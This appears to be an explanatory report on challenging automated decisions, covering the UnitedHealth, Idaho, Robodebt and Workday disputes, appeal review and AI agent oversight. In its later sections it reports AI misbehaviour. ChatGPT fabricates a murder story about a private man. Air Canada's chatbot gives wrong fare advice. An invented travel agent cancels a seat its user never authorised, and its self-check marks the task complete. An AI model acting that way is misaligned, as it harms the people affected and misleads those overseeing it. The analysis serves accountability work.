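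Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), his estate and other plaintiffs allege that the company let the nH Predict model override doctors despite knowing it had a "90% error rate". They also allege that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal.

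Both numbers are weakly supported. The complaint derives the 90 per cent from the share of denials reversed on appeal, and alleges even that only "upon information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for something they expect to prove later. The 0.2 per cent comes from a report on a different market, insurance plans sold under the Affordable Care Act. UnitedHealth Group denies the allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) and says that the 90 per cent appears to rest on data from the whole market. Potter describes a "BREAKING" post that was still spreading the figure in September 2026.

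Even if the 90 per cent figure were accurate and specific to UnitedHealth, it would describe only the denials that people challenged. It also wouldn't measure the error in nH Predict's estimates, which is the gap between the number of days the model predicts and the number a patient needs.

The more important question in the case is who made the coverage decisions. The remaining claims concern a promise in the plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make them. A spokesperson for Optum, a UnitedHealth company, says in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* that the tool is a guide and does not make these decisions. The complaint alleges that managers told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1 per cent of the tool's predictions and disciplined those who didn't. UnitedHealth denies this too. If the allegation is true, a patient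 can learn very little about who decided from a physician's name on a denial.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires the company to disclose to the plaintiffs how nH Predict works, whether its makers designed it to replace doctors' judgement, and how an internal AI review board oversaw it. The company may withhold the source code, data and rules. The order does not settle whether the tool decides coverage.

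The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than five years after Lokken's coverage ended.

### Does a human reviewer make the review real?

Many organisations respond to complaints about automated decisions by saying that a person checked the decision. Uber said this about drivers it had shut out of its app after its software flagged them for fraud, claiming that specialist staff had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that, for several of the drivers, Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than symbolic. In a related case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the lower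 court had found that software docked drivers' earnings with no human involved.

In the Uber ruling, the court looked for evidence of what the staff had contributed, and assessors can usefully do the same. An agency that says "a caseworker reviewed this" should be able to show what the caseworker read, what she was competent to judge, and what she could have changed.

Experiments give good reasons to ask for this. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and about 45 per cent. These specialists could see the image itself, which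 is far more than the caseworker on Ruth's call had.

People also seem to be bad at noticing biased advice. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) asked about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy to make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. These experiments tested people making a first decision, whereas a reviewer hearing an appeal has the advantage that somebody has told her what might be wrong.

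The reviewer can lose that advantage if the screen opens with "86, undeclared job". It would be better for her to read Ruth's objection and check the job with the employer before she sees the score. She also needs enough time, and the same freedom to reverse a decision as to uphold it. If reversing a decision requires a manager's signature and upholding it takes only a click, tired reviewers will mostly uphold it.

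### When a second look adds mistakes

Some people object that human review can make decisions worse, and some evidence supports them. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to reduce accuracy where the AI was better than the people and improve it where the people were better.

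The damage this does depends on which decisions reviewers see. Suppose 500 of 10,000 decisions are wrong, and affected people appeal 200 decisions, including 120 of the wrong ones. Reviewers correct 60 per cent of the wrong decisions they see, but also overturn 10 per cent of the right ones.

| | Review all 10,000 | Review the 200 appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 500 | 120 |
| Mistakes corrected | 300 | 72 |
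| New mistakes | 950 | 8 |
| Wrong after review | 1,150 | 56 |

The same reviewers more than double the mistakes if they recheck everything but halve them if they hear only appeals, because wrong decisions are much more common among the appeals. So the objection is a good reason not to have staff recheck every output of an accurate system, but a poor reason to deny Ruth a hearing.

The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. If a reviewer wrongly restores a payment, the agency loses some money and may get it back, but if she wrongly upholds a suspension, a family may lose its home. The agency can measure both kinds of mistake by having a second reviewer decide a sample of appeals without seeing the first result, and then investigating the cases where the two reviewers disagree.

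### Sending cases down the path

An assessor can test the whole procedure by filing realistic test cases, or by following real cases with the claimants' consent. Test cases allow cleaner comparisons because the assessor controls the facts and knows the right answer. Filing a false claim for benefits may be a crime, so a senior manager at the agency has to authorise the test cases and set up invented claimants, without telling the reviewers which cases are tests. The assessor should keep the number small, because each test case takes up time that reviewers could spend on someone who really has lost a payment.

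Some of the test cases should deserve to lose. A team that restores every payment would otherwise get a perfect result without reading anything. Others should differ in only one respect, such as the language of the complaint or whether the claimant has a letter from the employer. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

| Test case | First reply from a person | Decision | Reasons | Result |
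|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job belongs to someone else, employer's letter enclosed | 3 days | 19 days | Address the job | Payment restored |
| Same facts, no letter, asks the agency to contact the employer | 3 days | 41 days | "Score reviewed and confirmed" | Refused |
| Same facts and letter, by telephone in Polish | None | None | None | Closed as "payment query" |
| The job is the claimant's and she did not declare it | 4 days | 20 days | Address the job | Refused, correctly |

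The first two rows suggest that reviewers act on a document but won't make a telephone call, so anyone whose supposed employer ignores letters will lose. One case of each type can't establish that, and the assessor would want perhaps ten of each. If reviewers refused all ten claimants who had no letter, the true success rate for such cases would probably be below 26 per cent.

The assessor should record the time to an automatic acknowledgement separately from the time to a reply from someone who has read the complaint, because an agency may count a chatbot's instant answer as a response. To assess the reasons given in a reply, she can list the points in the complaint and mark which ones the reply addresses. A reply that addresses none of them scores zero, even if it is well written.

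The assessor can test a reviewer's power by asking the reviewer to show her, on a test claim, how to correct the job record, rerun the score and lift the suspension. She should note any step the reviewer has to request from another team and how long it takes. She should also ask how often managers blocked a reversal in the past year and whether reviewers have targets for the number of decisions they uphold.

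The assessor can learn things from real cases that she can't from invented ones, such as that a claimant has stopped opening letters because they frighten her. The assessor should interfere as little as possible, but if someone is about to miss a deadline, she should tell them and record that they would have dropped out at that point. She should also stay in touch after a person wins. The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that after successful appeals the company immediately requested new medical records and started the process again, which the company denies. For Ruth, the assessor should check that the missed payments have arrived, and check again after the next monthly score.

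## Does a successful challenge change the system, and do later updates keep the change?

Suppose Ruth wins her appeal and gets her missed payments. The employment feed may still wrongly match two hundred other claimants to strangers' jobs, and the same error may happen to Ruth again next month. Her win can have four different results.

| Result | In Ruth's case | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
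| One decision reversed | The agency restores Ruth's payment | Everyone else whom the feed mismatched is still without money |
| Similar past decisions corrected | The agency finds the other claimants with false matches and pays them too | Next month's feed makes new mistakes |
| Model or rule revised | The agency stops accepting matches on name and birth date alone | People it suspended earlier may never hear about it |
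| System withdrawn | The agency stops using the score | The same people may miss out, and the replacement may use the same feed |

An organisation can compensate people harmed by a system without changing it, or change the system before any challenge succeeds. Arkansas provided back pay to people whose home-care hours an algorithm had cut, but resisted having the algorithm audited or withdrawn. The chatbot company Character.AI restricted minors' access before any of the families suing it had won anything.

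### What happened in 43 disputes

Both examples come from *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), which traced 43 public disputes over AI from the first demand to the outcome. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", and got 296 results. They added cases from two earlier studies and from the news, and had 87 candidates after removing duplicates. They kept cases in which identifiable people made a specific demand of an identifiable organisation, and stopped adding more when new cases no longer produced new categories. One researcher coded all the cases and two others each checked half. The coders disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the second coder had found more evidence.

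Organisations usually pushed back, in six ways.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada blamed its chatbot |
| Deny or play down the harm | Cruise's first report left out that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian |
| Restrict who can challenge, or where | Clearview AI argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to a New York company |
| Defend the algorithm | Arkansas officials called theirs "much more objective" than human assessors |
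| Avoid scrutiny | Idaho called its formula for disability budgets a trade secret |
| Concede a little, or delay | Amazon appealed against a French fine for monitoring warehouse staff and carried on monitoring them |

The last response is the hardest for an assessor to spot, because a small concession can look like success.

Pi and colleagues identify five factors that influenced the outcomes: how clearly people could trace the harm to someone's decision, how much support and publicity they had, whether the organisation had a cheap alternative, whether anyone could enforce a ruling, and how the challengers framed the problem. They argue that one factor can't make up for another, so a large campaign doesn't help much against a company that no regulator can reach. They also think that tracing the harm matters most at the start of a dispute and enforcement matters most after a win.

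These are reasonable hypotheses, but the researchers drew the factors from the same 43 cases the factors are supposed to explain. The cases are also unusually public, as the researchers acknowledge. Nobody writes a news story about an agency quietly fixing a data feed after one phone call, or about most complaints that get nowhere, so the study can't show how often challenges succeed.

The outcome categories also have limits. The four categories are relief for individuals, repair or abandonment of the system, wider reform of policy or practice, and little or no change. None separately covers the search for similar past decisions. The paper's table lists 16 of the 43 cases as ending in abandonment, but Idaho was still using its budget tool, one of the 16, when a court held the state in contempt in 2025.

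### Idaho's unfinished win

Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities, pays for some adults with developmental disabilities to live at home instead of in an institution. Idaho sets each person's yearly budget with software that starts from a fixed sum and adds or subtracts money for each answer on an assessment form. For one woman's 2011 budget, it started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation.

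In July 2011, Idaho sent people notices that their budgets had been lowered. People who had lost support sued in January 2012, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, which represents them, says in its account of the case that the state refused to disclose its formula, calling it a "trade secret". A court order restored the earlier budgets while the case continued.

The lawsuit eventually exposed how the state had built the tool. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), the state started with 3,512 records, many of them wrong or incomplete, and its software could use only 733. A programme manager estimated that about 15 per cent of participants might need more than the tool gave them, but nobody had checked. The state had once let staff reconsider the tool's figures, and 62 per cent of budgets went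 up when they did, but it then abolished the practice.

The same manager testified that the department had always intended to test the tool regularly, but received legal advice to stop testing or improving it during the lawsuit. The challenge was therefore delaying the revision the challengers wanted.

Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it violated the participants' constitutional right to due process. In January 2017 the court approved a settlement covering about 4,000 people, according to National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. The settlement required a new way of setting budgets, with standards the state had to disclose. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2016) has a usefully strict definition of success, under which the new model counts as "fully implemented" on the day the old tool stops calculating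 people's budgets.

The state missed the goal of finishing in about two years, and the court set a new deadline of June 2022. As the replacement, Idaho had chosen the Supports Intensity Scale, an assessment that belongs to an outside publisher. In 2021 the participants' lawyers asked for the user's manual, and the publisher refused to release it. A judge ruled in 2023 that the state had to give the manual to people who needed it for an appeal or find another supplier (Lutz, 2023, *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*). The state asked the court to reconsider and lost again in March 2024 (ACLU of Idaho, 2025, *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool*). The publisher then stopped working with Idaho, which had to start again.

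A working group that included the participants' lawyers reviewed the assessment before the state chose it, but apparently nobody asked whether the people being assessed would be allowed to read the manual.

In March 2025 Winmill held the department in contempt (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, *Memorandum Decision & Order*, 2025). He called the question close, accepted that the department had made serious efforts, and found its original choice of assessment reasonable. But when federal pandemic money came with extra conditions, the department had postponed the launch without asking the court for more time. He ordered it to pay the participants' lawyers for one year of monitoring, but refused to impose new interim rules because he thought they would further delay the replacement.

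A court-appointed supervisor, Ruby Moore, had been working on the problem since November 2024. By September 2025 the state had a shortlist of three assessments and expected to choose one by the end of the year, according to the Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities' *Community NOW!*. But the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (January 2026) describes the department as "back to square one". It also presents the money set aside in 2022 for services under the settlement as a possible budget cut.

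The ACLU lists the case as "Won", which is fair for individual budgets. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare promises in *About the KW Lawsuit* that people's budgets will stay at the highest level they have received since July 2011. Thousands of people got the second result in the table but not the third.

In England, a similar dispute took days. In August 2020, after the government cancelled exams because of the pandemic, an algorithm lowered nearly 40 per cent of A-level grades. Students protested and threatened to sue, and the government went back to teachers' grades. In one announcement, it reversed individual results, corrected everyone else's and withdrew the algorithm. Pi and colleagues count this among four cases that ended in the year they began, all with obvious harm and a cheap alternative. In Idaho, the harm was obvious and a court could enforce its orders, but the state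 had no replacement ready. So it is worth asking an organisation early in a dispute what it would use if it had to switch the system off tomorrow.

Even a quick withdrawal may be temporary. The South Korean company Scatter Lab suspended its chatbot Lee Luda in January 2021 after it produced hate speech, and released a new version in 2022.

### Robodebt

Idaho needed a new model, but Australia could have fixed its Robodebt scheme by removing one step of arithmetic. Robodebt was a simple automated rule with no machine learning. From 2015 the Department of Human Services took people's yearly incomes from the tax office, divided them by 26, and treated the result as what they had earned in each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost her job and claimed benefits for six months, correctly reporting no income. The department would calculate that she had earned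 A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. She owed the money back unless she could prove otherwise.

Warnings reached the government early and often. A royal commission, which reported in July 2023, established most of this history.

| When | Warning or challenge | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advise that averaging may not fit the law | Nothing. The scheme starts the next year |
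| Early 2017 | Complaints multiply and the national ombudsman investigates | Clearer letters and more help by telephone. Averaging continues |
| From March 2017 | Tribunal member Terry Carney rules in several cases that an average can't prove a debt | The department doesn't appeal. Averaging continues |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice finds averaging unlawful | The advice stays a draft |
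| February 2019 | Madeleine Masterton sues in the Federal Court | The department recalculates her debt as zero. Averaging continues |
| November 2019 | A second case, brought by Deanna Amato, is close to judgment | The government stops raising debts from averages alone, and the court declares Amato's debt invalid |
| May 2020 | A class action is under way | The government promises to refund about A$721 million |

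Thirty-two months passed between Carney's first ruling and the change to the rule. Division by 26 is easy to understand, so complexity can't explain the delay. The department accepted its defeats case by case, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt couldn't learn of the rulings. Cancelling Masterton's debt also removed her reason to go to court. A high rate of successful appeals would have looked like evidence that review was working, while the department continued to send out invalid debts.

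An assessor in 2017 could have found the problem by sorting the department's tribunal losses by reason and checking who had to respond to each reason, and by when. The royal commission recommended a similar system for identifying tribunal decisions that raise significant legal or policy questions. In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million in compensation.

### Correcting what a language model says about someone

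The Robodebt rule was at least written down in one place. A language model stores what it has learned across billions of numbers, with no single entry for a person that staff could look up and correct.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI on this issue. In April 2024 it complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT gave the wrong birthday for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could block answers only by also blocking other information about him.

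The second complaint, filed with the Norwegian authority in March 2025, concerned a much more serious error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen, had asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was invented, but it included his real home town and the right number of children. By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb objected that the false information might still be in the model. Neither complaint had led to a published decision by the summer of 2025.

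A company can correct such a statement in three main ways, and each leaves something in place.

| Correction | What the company does | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Blocks a name or statement before the user sees it | The model. The statement may return in another language, with another spelling, or in a product without the filter |
| Retrieval fix | Has the system look up reliable pages and answer from them | The model. The statement may return when search is off or finds nothing |
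| Retraining | Trains the model further on corrected examples, or trains a new one on corrected data | Older versions and any copies that other people have downloaded. Further training may also fail on questions worded differently |

Filters are a fast but crude fix. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its answers instead of writing the name Brian Hood. ChatGPT had earlier described Hood, an Australian mayor, as a convicted criminal, when he had actually exposed the crime. The filter stopped ChatGPT from repeating the false claim, but it also made ChatGPT useless for any question about him or anyone else with his name.

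Even retraining the model on cleaned data would probably not have helped Holmen. If no document ever accused him of murder, there was nothing to delete. The model produced a plausible story about a name it had little information about. A filter on Holmen's name helps only him, but training the model to say when it lacks information about private individuals would address the cause and protect other people too, so it would count as a revision.

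The company could reasonably use a filter the same day, then fix retrieval, then change the training, as long as it tells the person which of these it has done. To check, an assessor could ask about him in 20 different ways, five times each, with search switched off. If the false story never appears in those 100 answers, its rate for questions of that kind is probably below 3 per cent, though this doesn't prove that the story has gone.

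### How an update can undo a correction

A correction may be lost when the system is updated. If it is a filter or an extra instruction, someone has to copy it to the new version. If it is a corrected entry in a file, the next delivery of data may overwrite it, so the other woman's job could reappear in Ruth's file. If the provider retrains its model on past cases and Ruth's suspension is still labelled as fraud, the new model will learn from that wrong label.

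An update can also create new mistakes even when it lowers the overall error rate. Suppose the old model gets 100 of 1,000 test cases wrong and the new one gets 80 wrong. The new model may have fixed 50 of the old mistakes and added 30 new ones. The people in those 30 cases would have received the right decision from the old model, so they had no reason to complain before the update.

The other danger is losing evidence. The provider has kept only its latest model, so nobody can rerun Ruth's claim. An agency that rents a model over the internet may have no control over when the provider retires it, so it needs a contract that keeps old versions available while people can still appeal. The agency can then fix a fault as soon as it finds it and still have the evidence for the tribunal. That would be much better than Idaho's approach of leaving the tool unchanged until the litigation ended.

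### Telling people that the system has changed

Even if the old and new models are both available, and the same claim scores 86 on one and 74 on the other, the caseworker may not know why. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where experts can't say why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous one on the same input. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) point out in *Update Opacity* that this can happen because nobody recorded the relevant information, because the user can't access it, or because it is too technical or too long to use in the time available.

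Announcing every update would not solve this, because people would soon stop reading the announcements. Ferrario and Hatherley propose announcing only those that change the system's behaviour by more than a set amount. The provider chooses a list of measurements *m*, such as accuracy, robustness and how well human oversight works. It records them when the system goes into use (*t*₀) and again after each update (*tᵢ*). Δ is a measure of the distance between the two lists, and ε is the threshold:

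Disclose the update if Δ(*m*(*t*₀), *m*(*tᵢ*)) > ε

The rule applies to updates that keep the system within the limits of its original assessment. A change that takes the system outside those limits would need a stronger response, such as a new assessment or a return to the old version.

Their example is an invented system that helps emergency doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on the spot, transfer them to a specialist centre, or wait and re-evaluate. After eight months, new software on the hospitals' CT scanners changes the images slightly, so the provider retrains the model. Overall accuracy improves a little, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate symptoms, and its recommendations in borderline cases change more often. What the doctors learned from experience about when to trust the system is now partly out of date.

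Under the proposal, doctors would see a short on-screen notice that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before, with a link to details. Managers and auditors would get a fuller record. Suppose instead that there is no notice. Four days after the update, a junior doctor who doesn't know about it keeps a patient who should have been transferred, and the patient gets worse. The provider can show that its model stayed within the approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew what had changed. The rule would require the provider either to disclose the update or to be able to defend its decision that the change was too small to mention.

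The rule depends heavily on what the provider measures. In this version, which uses invented figures, Δ is the sum of the differences and ε is 0.10.

| Measurement | At launch | After the update | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (AUROC) | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Calibration error | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Share of patients over 75 recommended for transfer | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Total | | | 0.13 |

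The total is above the threshold, so the doctors get their notice. If the provider had left out the third row, the total would be 0.01 and they would not get it.

Comparing every update only with the launch version can also leave large changes unannounced. If one update moves the system far from the launch version and the next moves it back, the second has a distance of zero and triggers no notice, even though the doctors have spent months getting used to the version in between. Measuring the distance from the previous version as well would fix this.

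The proposal is also untested, and its example is about informing staff. A patient, or a claimant like Ruth, needs a different notice. If an update corrects a fault that may have affected Ruth, she needs to know that the agency should review her old decision.

### Following complaints to a change

An assessor can start with complaints that the organisation has already accepted. She might draw 40 upheld complaints from between 12 and 18 months ago, so that there has been time to act on them, and find out what caused each mistake. A typing error in one file may need no more than a correction to that file. For any cause that could affect other people, she asks what the organisation changed, on what date, and how it knows that the change worked. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

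| Upheld complaints | Number |
|---|---|
| Cause affected one person only | 10 |
| Cause could affect others, and the organisation made a dated change | 12 |
| Cause could affect others, and the organisation recorded a reason for not changing anything | 6 |
| Cause could affect others, and there is neither a change nor a reason | 12 |

The typical time from complaint to revision should take into account complaints that did not lead to a revision. Suppose 30 complaints could have led to one, but only 12 did within a year, after 70 days on average. The organisation might report the 70 days, but the median for all 30 is more than a year. Assessors should measure the time from the first complaint about the fault, even if the organisation rejected that complaint and upheld a later one.

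The six recorded reasons may be good ones. For example, a stricter matching rule might protect people with common names but miss matches for people who recently changed their names when they married. The assessor should read the reasons and check whether anyone tested them. The 12 complaints with neither a change nor a reason are more worrying, because they suggest that the people who decide complaints and the people who run the system don't talk to each other.

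### Searching for the others

For each shared fault, the assessor asks the organisation to search its records for other people the fault may have harmed. In Ruth's case, the search would cover every suspended claim that the feed matched on name and birth date alone. If it returned 212 claims, the assessor would check some of them to see whether the agency looked at each case again, paid what it owed and told the person why.

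She also needs to check for false matches the search missed. If the agency suspended 9,000 other claims in the period, she could draw 300 at random and have someone investigate the job record behind each. Three more false matches in that sample would suggest about 90 among the 9,000, with a plausible range of roughly 20 to 260. The search may have missed them because the feed sometimes recorded a weak match as a strong one.

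The agency should pay people it finds without making them apply. Someone who never challenged the suspension is unlikely to fill in a form about it a year later, and may have moved.

### Running old complaints on new versions

Software engineers routinely use regression tests to keep old faults from coming back. When they fix a fault, they write a test that would have caught it and run that test on every later version. An organisation can do the same for each complaint that is upheld. It stores the information that led to the mistake and the result the person should have received, then reruns the case before every update goes live.

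A small set of tests might give these invented results:

| Test | Should be | Version 4.2 | Version 4.3 | Version 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job belongs to someone with the same name | Paid | Suspended | Paid | Suspended |
| Same, but one record has a middle name | Paid | Suspended | Suspended | Suspended |
| Pension counted twice | Paid | Suspended | Paid | Paid |
| Claimant really has an undeclared job | Suspended | Suspended | Suspended | Paid |

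Version 4.3 fixed the problem in the first complaint, but only for names that match exactly. Version 5.0 lost that fix and now also wrongly pays the claimant in the last row, who has an undeclared job. The agency should fix both problems before releasing version 5.0.

The agency should own these tests and keep some of them from the provider, since a provider that has seen every case can adjust its model to pass them without fixing the cause. The tests can use invented claimants with the same features as the real ones, so that Ruth's details don't stay in a test file for years. The agency also needs to review the right answers when the law or the benefit rules change. If the system is built on a language model, each test has to run many times, because the answer can vary between runs.

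The tests also have to cover the whole process, from the data feed to the payment. The false job on Ruth's file came from the feed, so a test that starts with the job already on her file wouldn't show whether the feed still adds it, even if the test were run on every future version of the model.

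## Who answers when several organisations or an AI agent stand behind an action?

The false job record on Ruth's file passed through three organisations before her rent money stopped. One company supplied the employment data, a second turned it into a score, and the agency suspended the payment. If Ruth asks each of them why, all three can give true answers that don't help her. The data company can say that it only passes on records and has never stopped anyone's benefit. The scoring company can say that its model scored the data it received, and the agency can say that it relied on two specialist suppliers.

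A system built on a language model often has four parties behind it, and each has a similar reply available.

| Party | What it controls | What it can truthfully say |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider, which trains the general-purpose model | Training and built-in safeguards | "We didn't choose what the model was connected to" |
| System provider, which builds a product on the model | Instructions, tools and logs | "Our customer set the permissions" |
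| Deployer, which uses the product in its own work | Whether to use it, on whom, and how people complain | "We can't see inside the software" |
| User, who tells the system what to do | The request | "I never asked for that" |

The most workable rule for affected people is that the deployer answers first. It chose to use the system on them, it usually knows who they are, and it can refuse to buy from a supplier that won't hand over records when someone complains. But a deployer can't answer some questions alone, as a long-running American lawsuit shows.

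### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him, according to Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (2026).

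Mobley sued the supplier, Workday, rather than the employers, and Workday objected that it doesn't hire anyone for its customers. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that he could sue Workday as the employers' agent, because he alleged that the employers had handed Workday the traditional job of screening out applicants. She dismissed his separate claim that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed older applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 a federal judge let claims under California law go ahead because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated against anyone.

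Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings that Workday made on 10 November 2026. Workday asked the court to break up the group of applicants suing over age, and to refuse to let applicants sue together over race, sex, age and disability. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, that two companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

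This reply is partly fair. Applicants described rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature, and from nearly 500 that had not. A rejection is therefore poor evidence that the software influenced the decision.

Workday also says there is "no evidence" that its AI features scored the great majority of the 15,000. That may be a good legal argument, but it is a bad sign for answerability. Whether software scored an application is one of the simplest questions an applicant can ask, and the filings don't settle it for any applicant. Someone presumably knew at the time which features were turned on for each job. Pi and colleagues advise people who contest AI to map the supply chain early, but an applicant sees only the employer's name on the form.

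The supplier also has to answer for patterns across employers, because no single employer can see them. Suppose a screening tool passes 35 per cent of younger applicants and 30 per cent of older ones. An employer with 100 applicants in each group would expect a gap of five people, but chance alone typically moves the gap by about seven, so nobody there would notice the pattern. Across 100 such employers, the expected gap grows to 500 people, while chance typically moves it by only about 66.

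Finding the gap requires pooled results and the applicants' ages. Workday says the data it disclosed in the case contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. The company is right that pooling can mislead if employers set up the features differently, but recording each employer's setup would remedy that.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline blamed its own chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot on the airline's website told him he could buy a ticket straight away and claim the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. According to a page the chatbot linked to, the airline didn't give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay him the difference.

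Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, interpreted this as suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected the idea. It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether on an ordinary page or from a chatbot, and that a customer had no reason to trust one more than the other. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

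The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the facts were unusually simple. Moffatt was the airline's own customer, he had talked to the chatbot himself, and he had a screenshot. A person harmed by an agent that works for somebody else may have none of these advantages.

### What the public can see of AI agents

AI agents are appealing mostly because they can change a record, send a message or buy something without asking the user about every step. But a user who stops watching can no longer step in, so control passes to the software around the model, which determines what the agent may access, what gets recorded and when the agent must stop. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) calls this software the harness and examines how much of it outsiders can see.

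They read 63 public documents about systems that act, of which 46 were research papers. The other 17 included technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. For each document they recorded whether it described a given function clearly or partly, left it unclear, or showed that it was missing.

| Function | Clearly visible | Partly visible | Clearly or partly |
|---|---|---|---|
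| Tool mediation (which tools the agent acts through) | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Monitoring traces | 37 | 23 | 60 |
| Checkpoints before an action takes effect | 6 | 40 | 46 |
| A validator independent of the agent | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Contestability | 1 | 28 | 29 |

The researchers chose public documents with enough detail to study (a purposive sample). The companies may have controls that they don't describe, so the counts can't show how many agents lack a complaints route. The selection rule also raises the counts at the top of the table, because a document qualified only if it showed at least one mechanism through which an agent acts. One person did the main coding, with no independent second set of codes to compare it with.

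The last column, which adds the first two, shows how much the results depend on how strictly the descriptions are judged. A document that mentions "human review" without specifying when it happens counts as partial. If partial descriptions are accepted, most of the gap between traces and checkpoints closes, but contestability still comes last. The only document that described contestability clearly was about designing contestable AI in general, not about an agent.

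Shi and DiFranzo acknowledge that research papers would not usually contain a complaints procedure, but the 17 other documents had the same pattern. Of the 63 documents, 30 clearly recognised effects on people other than the user, but these seldom provided a way for those people to find out about the effects or object to them.

### Cancelling somebody else's seat

Shi and DiFranzo propose following one action through seven stages, from permission to contestation, to find where the chain breaks. In an invented case, Marta and her father Josef have flights to Lisbon under one booking. Marta can't go, so she tells an online travel agency's AI agent to "cancel my Lisbon trip". The agent cancels both seats, and Josef finds out when he tries to check in.

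The travel agency is the deployer. It bought the agent from a software company, which built it on another company's model. Josef has never used the agent or the model.

| Stage | What someone should be able to establish | Josef's case |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who authorised what, and for whom | Marta meant her own seat, but her login let the agent cancel his too |
| Action | Which step had the effect | One request to the airline cancelled the whole booking |
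| Trace | What links the request to the effect | The log has Marta's words, the agent's request and the airline's confirmation |
| Checkpoint | Where somebody could have stopped it | The agent asked Marta "Shall I go ahead?" without mentioning Josef |
| Validation | Who checked the action, and against what | The same model reread the conversation and marked the task complete |
| Recovery | What anyone can undo or make good | The airline has resold the seat, and a new one costs more |
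| Contestation | Who can object, where, and with what result | The complaint form requires a login and a case number, which only Marta has |

An engineer could use the excellent trace to replay the whole episode in a minute, and an assessor who checked only the logs would probably be impressed. But the first failure came earlier, at the permission stage, when the agent treated everything Marta's login allowed as something she had authorised.

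The checkpoint came at the right time but failed because "Shall I go ahead?" didn't give her the information she needed to catch the mistake. Asking "Cancel the seats of Marta and Josef? Josef's ticket is non-refundable" would probably have saved his trip. Asking her to approve every step would not be an improvement. Shi and DiFranzo warn that people who are constantly asked for approval start agreeing out of habit, and they suggest pausing before changes that are hard to reverse or that affect someone else.

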